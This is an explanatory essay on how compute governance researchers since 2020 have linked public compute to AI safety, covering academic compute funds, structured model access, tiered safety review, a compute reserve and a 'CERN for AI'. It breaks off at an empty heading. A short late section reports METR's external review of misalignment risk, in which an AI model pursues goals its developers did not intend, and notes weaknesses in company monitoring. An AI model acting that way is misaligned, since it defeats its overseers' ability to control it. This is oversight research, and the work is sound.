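# Public compute and AI safety in the work of compute governance researchers, 2020 to 2026

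## The 2020 proposal to fund compute so that academics can check companies' claims

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Public compute is compute that a government owns, or that it buys or subsidises for chosen users. Since 2020, some researchers have argued that governments should supply more of it to make AI safer. Between them, they give three reasons: outsiders could check what companies say about their systems, safety researchers need compute for their work, and states could more easily verify agreements with one another.

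A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the function, measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A single Nvidia H100, the dominant AI chip of 2024, would need about 25 years to do that many operations at 40% of its peak speed. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips.

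Demand for compute has grown fast. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular. According to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and needed as much power as 250,000 American households.

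Governments supply compute in three main ways. A state can own the machine, as the US government owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It can give researchers credits to spend with cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Or it can buy computing time in bulk, using its size to bargain for a lower price, and pass that time on to researchers. With credits or bulk purchase, a private firm usually still runs the machines.

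Most of the people who have linked public compute to AI safety are researchers in compute governance, which studies how chips and data centres can be used to observe, steer or restrict AI development. The field is small, and its members often write papers together. They work at institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Epoch AI, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and some work at AI companies.

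### From a company's statement to a verifiable claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, has fifty-nine authors, drawn from these researchers and their colleagues in academia and industry. They objected that AI companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Airline passengers, they pointed out, trust the laws, institutions and engineering practices around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test with evidence and argument.

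Of their ten recommendations, the last concerns compute. Academics have no financial stake in a company's product, which makes them good checkers, but they lack the machines to examine systems that take a lot of computing. Government funding bodies should therefore "substantially increase funding of computing power resources for researchers in academia". Others had asked for academic computing credits before. Brundage and colleagues singled out one benefit, the checking of industry's claims, and listed four uses:

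- Open alternatives to commercial models. Academics could train and release systems like the ones companies sell. In 2020 hardware was often the missing ingredient, because companies still published most of their methods.
- Local stress-testing. Outsiders can probe a model remotely by sending it inputs, but a copy on their own machines makes testing easier and may bring out faults that remote testing misses. Some language models had already outgrown a single computer.
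- AI that tests AI. Automated tests that adapt as they go can hunt for failures and hidden biases, and the hunt may take more and more compute as models become more complex.
- Replication of claims about compute requirements. When a company reports how much compute a training run took, another team can repeat the run and compare.

If a company says that its new model is safe and was cheap to train, nobody can test the claim until the company makes it specific enough to be proved false. For example, the company could say that the model gives dangerous chemical advice in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts and that its training took a stated number of operations. It would also have to release whatever the test requires, either the model itself or a full account of the training. An academic team could then send the model tens of thousands of prompts, or repeat the training, and publish the result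 next to the company's figure. Public compute would provide the machines for this work. Without it, the claim would be testable in principle, but only the company and its competitors, which all have money at stake, would have the machines to test it.

The compute figure is hard to check. Developers have no common standard for counting compute, because chips work at different levels of numerical precision and many projects start from a model that someone else has trained. Two honest teams could report different totals for the same run, so Brundage and colleagues separately called for at least one AI lab to account for a single project's compute in great detail.

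They also qualified the proposal, with many of the caveats in footnotes. A checker may need far less compute than the developer, because training a model takes more compute than running it. The authors still assumed that more compute would help, and called this assumption conservative, partly because a checker may have to run a model very many times. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already gave academics some computing, but such programmes depend on how well the company is doing, and the authors did not want scrutiny to rely on them. They acknowledged that public money has other uses and that a government could come to rely too heavily on one supplier.

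They also raise three broader problems that more compute would not solve. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, so a system's score on a safety test is easier to check than a claim that the system is safe. Claims that outsiders can check may still go unchecked if no customer or regulator asks. And when a check shows a claim to be false, the people harmed by the system may lack the power to make the company change anything.

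### How much companies publish

Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal under what they called a "norm in AI development of largely-open publication of research". Replication depends on that norm, because a team that does not know a model's size, data or training method cannot repeat the training run, even if it has the hardware.

The best measurement of openness in the years around the proposal comes from Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* sampled 565 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 94 that presented a new model. (Tamay Besiroglu was also among the 59 people who wrote the 2020 proposal.) Researchers had released the code for 69 of the 94. All-academic teams released theirs 81% of the time, and the regression implies a rate of about 49% for all-industry teams, 32 percentage points lower. The industry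 estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, and the standard error is compatible with anything from roughly 19% to 80%. Code release also became more common over the period, which ended in 2021.

However, conference papers cover only the work that companies choose to publish, and the bigger change since 2020 has happened outside those papers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted the model's size and training compute. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies tend to be less public about their research than universities and are often vague about the number and size of their largest machines. The norm that the proposal relied on no longer holds for many of the models people most want to check.

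Some companies release models for anyone to download, and academics use them heavily. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021 that studied it or experimented on it, about 3% of the conference's papers and more than three times the number in 2019. An academic group with a moderate grant of compute can stress-test a model like this, so public compute helps most with models that developers have already opened to scrutiny. With closed models, academics lack the access they need for local testing and replication. They can still test the model remotely or train an open substitute, but training one is expensive and the substitute may not share the original's faults. For this reason, the 2022 proposals addressed access to companies' models.

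### Whether compute is what academics lack

The gap in compute between leading companies and academic researchers got its usual name, the compute divide, a few months after the proposal. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large firms and elite universities had increased their presence since deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the divergence between the firms and non-elite universities to differences in access to compute. This divide separates elite universities from other universities, which complicates any plan to help academics as a single group.

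Besiroglu and colleagues used a dataset of 650 notable models to measure the gap between academia and industry. Of the models that ranked in the top quarter for compute use when they were made, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced 81% in 2022. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs made 16 on their own and academic institutions made one. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'. The protein model ProtT5-XXL, the largest academically led model of its type, ran on public compute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute used by industry's largest model.

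These figures show where academics are absent, but not how much of that absence is due to a lack of chips. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested several causes. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom university groups rarely employ, and academics often prefer questions that need little computing.

Micah Musser and colleagues at CSET surveyed AI researchers in mid-2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey's design. The team collected addresses for 27,172 US-based researchers who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from under 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

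Respondents rated talent as much more important than compute. Some 90% said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents gave up or turned down projects more often for lack of data or colleagues than for lack of compute. Academics had spent less money on computing than industry researchers, but reported about the same number of GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) on their most compute-intensive project. Asked what government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute.

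This counts against the 2020 proposal, but less than it first appears to. As Gelles and colleagues acknowledged, a GPU-hour on an old chip counts the same as one on a new chip, so equal hours can represent very different amounts of computation. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and someone who does that will not report compute as an obstacle. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the surge of work on large language models that followed.

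More important, the survey describes AI researchers in general, while the proposal needs only the few who would examine the largest systems. The evidence on those few agrees with Besiroglu and colleagues. Heavy users of compute worried most about future access, especially the academics among them, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their supply. The survey does undercut the idea of spreading compute thinly over the whole profession. CSET warned that a large public programme might widen the inequalities it was meant to reduce, because the people best placed to use more compute already have a good deal of it. A programme meant for checking claims would do better to fund a limited number of teams, and to pay for their engineers as well as their chips.

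### Public and private budgets in 2026

Even a few well-supported teams would face companies whose lead in compute has kept growing. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when they started operating. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines of mixed ownership made up the rest. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the true shift may be larger because governments disclose more than companies do. The biggest public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them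 doubles about every two years.

Ownership has also become more concentrated among the companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments have tried to respond with "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that states outside the US support in their national interest. These projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies, not states, appear to own most of them. Academics can rent compute from the owners, but even a short rental of more than a few thousand chips can cost more than a university group can afford.

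Europe has one of the more ambitious plans for catching up. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion ($33 billion) for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). "Mobilise" usually covers private as well as public money. A dispute over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 had kept the plan from properly starting, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

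Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon forecast capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. The whole European gigafactory plan, $33 billion for seven sites, equals about sixteen days of the four companies' spending. The comparison is rough, since some of the companies' money goes on things other than AI and the European money would be spread over several years. Even so, the plan averages $4.7 billion per site, less than the hardware of Colossus alone cost by early 2025. The gigafactories are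 also meant to make European industry competitive, so academics who want to check a company's claims would have to compete for time on them.

No public budget now under discussion would therefore come close to giving academics as much compute as companies have, but checking companies' claims takes less. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. By that estimate, a public machine a fifth the size of Colossus could repeat one such run, if its owners gave up months of other work and the developer had published the method. Running and probing a finished model takes far less compute still. Brundage and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a checker may not need a developer's resources. This has turned out to be the strongest part of their case, provided that the checker can obtain the model.

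## The 2022 proposals on model access and safety conditions, and what followed

In 2022 the US government was planning a compute fund for academics, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It would give researchers government data and computing time, either on its own machines or as cloud credits. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, writing for GovAI in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), thought the plan left out the models that anyone checking a company's claims would need. They recommended that the NAIRR also offer structured access, which means letting people use or study a model on its host's servers, under rules, without giving them a copy.

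### Why a compute fund should also offer models

Anderljung and colleagues based the recommendation on a forecast that developers would stop releasing copies of their best models and offer them only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can charge for each use and cut off abusers, but it can do neither once people have downloaded a copy. Academics could not afford to train substitutes, since Google's PaLM, then the newest leading language model, had cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million to train.

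An API also means that researchers don't have to run a large model themselves. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the UK government, gave the example of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM needs about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load. An Nvidia server with enough memory cost more than $199,000.

Researchers who work through an API do not get the local copies that Brundage and colleagues had wanted for stress-testing. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that a download gives researchers more freedom, but thought a good API could close much of the gap. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3 (train it a little further on their own data) without downloading it. Outsiders could in principle also study a model's inner workings remotely.

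Their design centred on a hosting platform where researchers could query models, fine-tune them, examine their internals and compare several at once. The platform would host some models on the NAIRR's servers and connect researchers to others that stayed with their developers, who often want to keep control. Researchers could use their NAIRR compute budgets on either kind. Without that rule, they could use public compute only for work on models already released.

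Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to be the hardest to win over. The fund could pay them and protect their intellectual property with strong cybersecurity. Outside vetting might also make the public more likely to believe companies' safety claims. Anderljung and colleagues were encouraged that Facebook and Twitter had recently opened interfaces for outside researchers. (Companies can also withdraw voluntary access, as Twitter did in 2023 when it ended free access to its main data interface.) The fund would have more leverage in other cases. It could expect anyone who trained a model on NAIRR compute to put it on the platform, and the government could require agencies to submit their own high-stakes models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with academics who wanted to share models with one another, and approaching companies once that worked.

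To prevent misuse, the platform would open most models to any researcher but require an application for the dangerous ones. It could limit what users ask of a model or how they modify it, and its operators would watch for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political text. These safeguards complicate safety research, because a tester looking for dangerous answers sends much the same prompts as a criminal. The platform would therefore have to rely mainly on the application stage to decide in advance who may send such prompts.

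### What $24 bought in 2022

The plan looked affordable because studying a model costs so little next to training one. Anderljung and colleagues took the example of a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They guessed that its authors had sent the model at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received 10,000 replies of the same length:

- 10,000 × (20 + 20) = 400,000 tokens
- 400,000 tokens at $0.06 per 1,000 = $24

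They rounded this up to a ceiling of $100 and calculated the cost of giving every AI doctoral student in the US five times as much. About 4,700 such students graduate each year after roughly four years of study, so about 19,000 are enrolled at any one time. At $500 each, the total is $9.5 million, about what it cost to train Gopher, a language model DeepMind built in 2021.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay for a hundred of the bias studies or nearly five students' entire budgets. At that rate, the $9.5 million meant for 19,000 students would cover about sixteen OpenAI researchers for a working year.

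The two figures measure different things, however. The students' money would have bought answers from a model under study, whereas OpenAI's researchers also hand research tasks to AI agents, which write code and monitor training runs. List prices also probably overstate what this costs OpenAI. A bias study of the same design might still cost tens of dollars, but a grant sized for putting questions to a model would not let an outsider work as company researchers do. At the OpenAI median rate, an academic using agents to run the adaptive tests that Brundage and colleagues hoped for would spend $500 in less than two hours, assuming an eight-hour day.

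### Safety review that grows with the grant

Someone could also use public compute to build a dangerous model. The NAIRR's planners had proposed safeguards for sensitive data, but GovAI thought they had not done enough about the AI systems researchers might create. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, therefore proposed tiered access, under which projects that receive more public compute face more safety review. They made the same proposal to the UK government five weeks later.

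A researcher with a small grant might only have to describe the project and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would spot-check whether the compute was used for the stated purpose. A large project would face an extended review and have to follow the risk management framework that the US standards agency, NIST, was then writing. It would also need a policy on how to publish and use the model. The NAIRR could require external audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, or it could give a few dozen researchers early access and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

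Heim and Anderljung argued for using compute as the criterion because models tend to perform better the more compute goes into them, and a more capable model has more uses, good and bad. There was no agreed measure of data quality to use instead. Reviewers also could not rely on a model's intended use alone. Scientists had recently set an AI tool for drug discovery to search for toxic molecules rather than safe ones, and it produced candidates that it rated as deadlier than known chemical weapons.

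That example also counts against the proposal, since a specialised tool may need little compute and its makers could pass through the lowest tier with a signature. Heim and Anderljung partly allowed for this by suggesting stricter rules for high-risk fields such as health care, and different thresholds for different kinds of model, because the best protein-folding models need far less compute than the best language models.

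They proposed setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute in the final training run of a leading system. Training compute was doubling about every six months, a rate that multiplies it by 256 in four years, so a fixed number of operations would soon have covered ordinary projects. A fractional threshold rises with training compute, but an equally capable model therefore gets a lighter review each year. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers, now awards up to a million GPU-hours to a project. On H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than half of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022 and well under 1% of the leading training runs of 2025. With the threshold at 10%, a project of that size would have needed an external audit in 2022 but only a signature in 2025.

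### Cash or compute, and the UK's answer

In the UK submission, Heim and Anderljung also asked whether academics would do better with money to spend on people, data or compute as they saw fit, instead of a compute fund. Researchers might choose better than a central planner. But university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy, and a national fund could negotiate lower prices or, with enough demand and expertise, build its own cluster. Heim and Anderljung left the question open and asked the government to look into it.

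Later evidence favours cash, or at least spending on more than chips. In CSET's survey from the same summer, more researchers wanted grants than compute. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It reported that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of chips, and may also need better support, software and training. Tiered access, however, gives a government a reason to provide compute instead of cash, because whoever runs the machine can check what is running on it, while a funder that gives cash has to rely on the recipient's reports.

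Another group of AI governance experts sent the same UK review a broader proposal, *Future of compute review*, which is in the University of Cambridge's repository. They wanted more compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security, and they too suggested access to trained models through APIs. They also wanted the government to monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development more broadly, with tiers based on the amount of compute. Unlike GovAI's tiers, which would bind only people who accept public compute, these could also cover companies that buy their own.

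The UK's Future of Compute Review, published in March 2023, recommended creating AIRR, but dealt with the risks of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and proposed nothing practical about them. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, called this a missed opportunity. Its five signatories asked for tiered access at AIRR, and for API access there to the leading companies' models as well as compute. They also wanted companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and compute providers to check who their largest customers were.

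They went further than GovAI on this last point. They wrote that if the aim was for academics to scrutinise frontier models, access to models that companies had already built might achieve it more directly than a national computing resource. Three of the five, Avin, Anderljung and Sastry, had also signed the 2020 proposal to fund more academic compute.

### Who has received the compute

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. This gave American academics a small version of what GovAI had proposed, a budget to spend on company-hosted models, but the budget came from the company whose models they would be studying.

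A separate $9 million NSF grant, also in 2024, funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is closer to the hosting platform. Led by Northeastern University, it lets researchers remotely inspect and alter the internal workings of large models while they run. This solves the problem that models such as BLOOM are too big for a university group's computers. The service works only with models whose developers have released the parameters, so it does not provide access to closed models.

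Tiered review has made less progress. Davies and Vipra found that the NAIRR pilot and the British schemes awarded compute mainly on research merit. Governments in most of the places they studied were exploring conditions on how the compute is used, most commonly requirements to publish openly or adopt particular licences. Safety requirements were also listed but were less common. A requirement to publish openly could work against structured access if it led a project to release a model that GovAI would have kept behind an API.

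AIRR consists mainly of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In November 2023 the government promised its new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access. Other researchers have to compete for time. The government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered awards of 200,000 to a million GPU-hours, the smallest of which would nearly be enough to train GPT-3. The awards were for projects in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and for work on automating scientific discovery. AI safety was not among the priority fields.

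A panel of independent experts judged the applications against four criteria. One covered "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", the part of the call closest to GovAI's proposal. This criterion applied equally to the smallest and largest projects, so projects using more compute did not get more review. Applicants also had to show that they had used such chips before, which favours groups that already have some compute, as CSET had feared.

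In April 2026 the government opened AIRR to start-ups through its £500 million Sovereign AI fund. Computer Weekly's *UK's Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* (2026) named the first six recipients, which can each get up to a million free GPU-hours. They include Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which makes coding agents for defence and other regulated industries. The others work in fields such as world simulation and engineering biology, and none of the six fields is AI safety. The condition the government attached to some of the awards was financial: a right of first refusal on investing in the company.

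Demand has far exceeded supply. By June, more than 200 start-ups had applied for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), and the fund doubled the compute on offer. Meeting all those requests would occupy all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for about seventeen months. The government plans to expand the country's public compute twenty-fold within five years. Until then, hours given to start-ups are unavailable to safety researchers, and neither the science call nor the start-up scheme reserves any time for safety researchers.

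### What outside checkers lacked in 2026

More compute would have done little to help some of the outside reviewers most closely involved in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

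Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence for this review. The report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic with a supercomputer but only the public version would not have seen these examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither.

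METR has since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" from October. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

METR published two reports in November after what it called a high-access assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research.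 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objected to this kind of reliance on private judgment, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from evidence they cannot see. Cotra also doubted there was much to verify yet, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Brundage and colleagues had asked for such claims in 2020. Until companies make them, academics with public compute have little to test.

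Other kinds of scrutiny do need compute. To find out how misalignment arises, for instance, researchers may have to train a model several times on different data, and disclosure doesn't give them the compute to do that. Public money could also make evaluators more independent. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but anyone who tests a model with free credits from its developer depends on that developer. A public budget that researchers can spend on company-hosted models, as GovAI proposed in 2022, would address the financial dependence at modest cost, though the company would still decide whether to give them access.

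## The 2024 case for steering AI through state-held chips

The proposals of 2020 and 2022 would have given compute to people who check or study AI, and mostly left companies' own chips alone. In February 2024, nineteen researchers, including Sastry, Heim, Brundage, Anderljung and Avin, published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered what governments could do with control over the chips themselves. It argued that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to govern, and that governments could use them to watch AI development, steer it and enforce rules on it.

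The paper explores options without recommending any. Its authors differed widely over which, if any, would be desirable, and authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Several worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called it healthy to suspect bias towards AI developers for that reason.

### Why chips are easier to govern than models

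Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues named four properties that help a government control them:

- Detectability. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.
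- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Researchers' talent has no comparable measure.
- Concentrated supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing AI chips for data centres.

These properties help least with small, specialised models, which were also a weak point of tiered access. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth as much training compute as models like GPT-4. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a rule covering dangerous models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

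Sastry and colleagues sorted possible policies into three groups by purpose. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation means steering AI by changing who gets compute and for what purpose. Enforcement means preventing or punishing breaches of the rules. Public compute falls under allocation, and the paper's standard examples are governments funding AI supercomputers and sharing out time on them, as in the NAIRR.

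### Defences first, and wider access

The paper's first reason for allocating compute is to favour beneficial technology, especially technology that protects people from other technology. The argument is that, as chips get cheaper and algorithms need less compute, a dangerous capability that only a few large data centres can produce today will come within reach of many groups, on hardware too common to police. Until then, a government can direct the largest machines towards defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. It could then pay for people to run the defensive models, or require projects that used subsidised compute to release their models openly.

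Governments may have little time to act. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A government that starts building a supercomputer only when a dangerous capability appears will probably finish too late. It would need to already have chips, or a contract to take over rented ones quickly, along with people who know how to use them.

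Sastry and colleagues warned that subsidised projects need oversight too. They expected most academics and nonprofits to use the compute well, but poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. GovAI's tiered access was one answer to this problem.

The second use is redistribution, since export controls can take compute away from rival countries and subsidies can bring it to universities, start-ups and poorer countries. Shipping chips to a country without enough electricity or cooling water would achieve little, so Sastry and colleagues suggested reserving part of existing data centres for such users at a reduced price. The argument for widening access is more about fairness than safety. Sastry and colleagues noted that spreading compute across more states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use, and that states with little compute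 often have little capacity to supervise it.

### How a compute reserve would work

The third use is to change the overall pace of AI progress. The simplest way to slow it would be a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. A quota would raise prices, discourage investment in new factories and probably cut chipmakers' profits, which would turn powerful companies against it. It would also give the government no say in who gets the chips.

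Sastry and colleagues described a compute reserve, a public body that would buy most or all new cutting-edge chips and control how fast they reach users. One government or several could run it. It would pay market prices, so chipmakers would still have a reason to expand. About every six months, it would review whether safety measures had kept up with AI progress and decide how many chips to sell or lease. It could turn away unvetted buyers who wanted large numbers of chips, and tell companies what they had to show before it released more.

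Suppose the world has 1,000,000 AI chips installed and customers order 200,000 more in six months. If the reserve releases half of the new chips, the usable stock grows by 10% instead of 20%. If orders stay at 20% of the usable stock every six months and the reserve keeps releasing half, the stock takes about 3.6 years to double instead of 1.9. After two years, however, the reserve would hold about 464,000 chips. Releasing them all at once would expand the usable stock by almost a third, so a reserve that never cleared its backlog would create the potential for a sudden jump in AI progress.

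The reserve would not affect the million chips already installed. Google reported that 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021 went to running models rather than training them. If 60% of the installed chips run models, companies could replace all 100,000 withheld chips by moving one-sixth of the chips that run models to research, though they would then serve fewer customers. The reserve also would not directly slow the improvement of algorithms. If better algorithms let each chip do 30% more useful work over the same six months, effective capacity would grow by 43% with the reserve and 56% without it.

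Buying the chips would also be expensive. If chips account for half of the roughly $730 billion that the four big technology companies forecast in capital spending for 2026, holding back half of six months' purchases would tie up about $90 billion, nearly three times the whole European gigafactory plan. Stored chips lose value as better ones appear. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years, which implies a loss of 13–16% in six months, or $12 billion to $15 billion on that stock.

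Sastry and colleagues suggested that the reserve could recover some of the money by renting out held chips for graphics, lower-risk AI projects or a joint international project. This would make the reserve less effective at slowing AI down, because a company that rents held chips to answer customers' questions can move its own chips from that job to training. The reserve would have to monitor its renters' other machines or accept that it would slow AI down less as its rental income grew.

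The authors also expected such a large buyer to push up chip prices, although it might negotiate discounts. Their most serious objection was political. They compared the reserve to central banks and to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, but called control over the pace of a whole technical field a power "that society rarely entrusts to policymakers". Officials could favour some companies or punish others, and if the reserve were the only source of new chips, a company they refused could not buy them elsewhere.

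### A "CERN for AI"

The fourth use is a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, in which countries share the cost of computers that few could afford alone. Sastry and colleagues distinguished several versions. One would provide compute for any large AI research project, as a bigger NAIRR might. Another would train frontier models itself. A third would work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and a fourth would work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

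The claims about legitimacy and safety apply mainly to the version that trains frontier models. A private company that builds such a model makes decisions that could affect everyone, and an international body with accountable member states would have a better claim to make those decisions. A joint project might also be cheaper to make safe. If every frontier developer needs strong security and a large safety team, five companies must each pay for both. Member states could stop the project when one of them had serious concerns. Some of the reasoning also concerned building trust between rivals.

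The main counterargument, which the paper gives in a footnote, is that several developers trying different approaches to safety might innovate faster and share what they learn. A single body would also be a single target for capture, and in the worst case an oppressive government could monopolise the technology. Sastry and colleagues found no agreement on how to govern such a project, which would be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history.

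Brundage later tried to fill in the details. The plan that Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sets out has four steps for a growing coalition of companies and countries:

1. They design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on conditions for building more capable systems.
3. They combine compute, staff and technical secrets to take AI well beyond human abilities.
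4. They distribute the benefits, including weaker versions of the systems.

A project far ahead of everyone else could spend more time on safety, and the best security engineers would no longer be split among competing companies. But Brundage expected the third step to speed up progress, because no company has most of the relevant compute and each knows techniques that the others don't. The safety case therefore depends on finishing the first two steps before the third. Governments in a hurry might pool chips first and accelerate the technology they meant to make safe. Brundage thought that even a relatively reckless joint effort might be safer than the present competition, but gave little evidence for this.

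Brundage would keep the technology in one project but limit the concentration of power by requiring a wide range of parties to approve major decisions. People chosen by lottery might make some of these decisions. Brundage conceded that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy and said the plan was far from ready for policymakers.

*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a CERN-like institution devoted to trustworthy AI and also presents it as a way to revive Europe's technology industry. Work on these two aims would compete for machine time, just as academics could face competition for it at the gigafactories.

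### Whether a government has to own the chips

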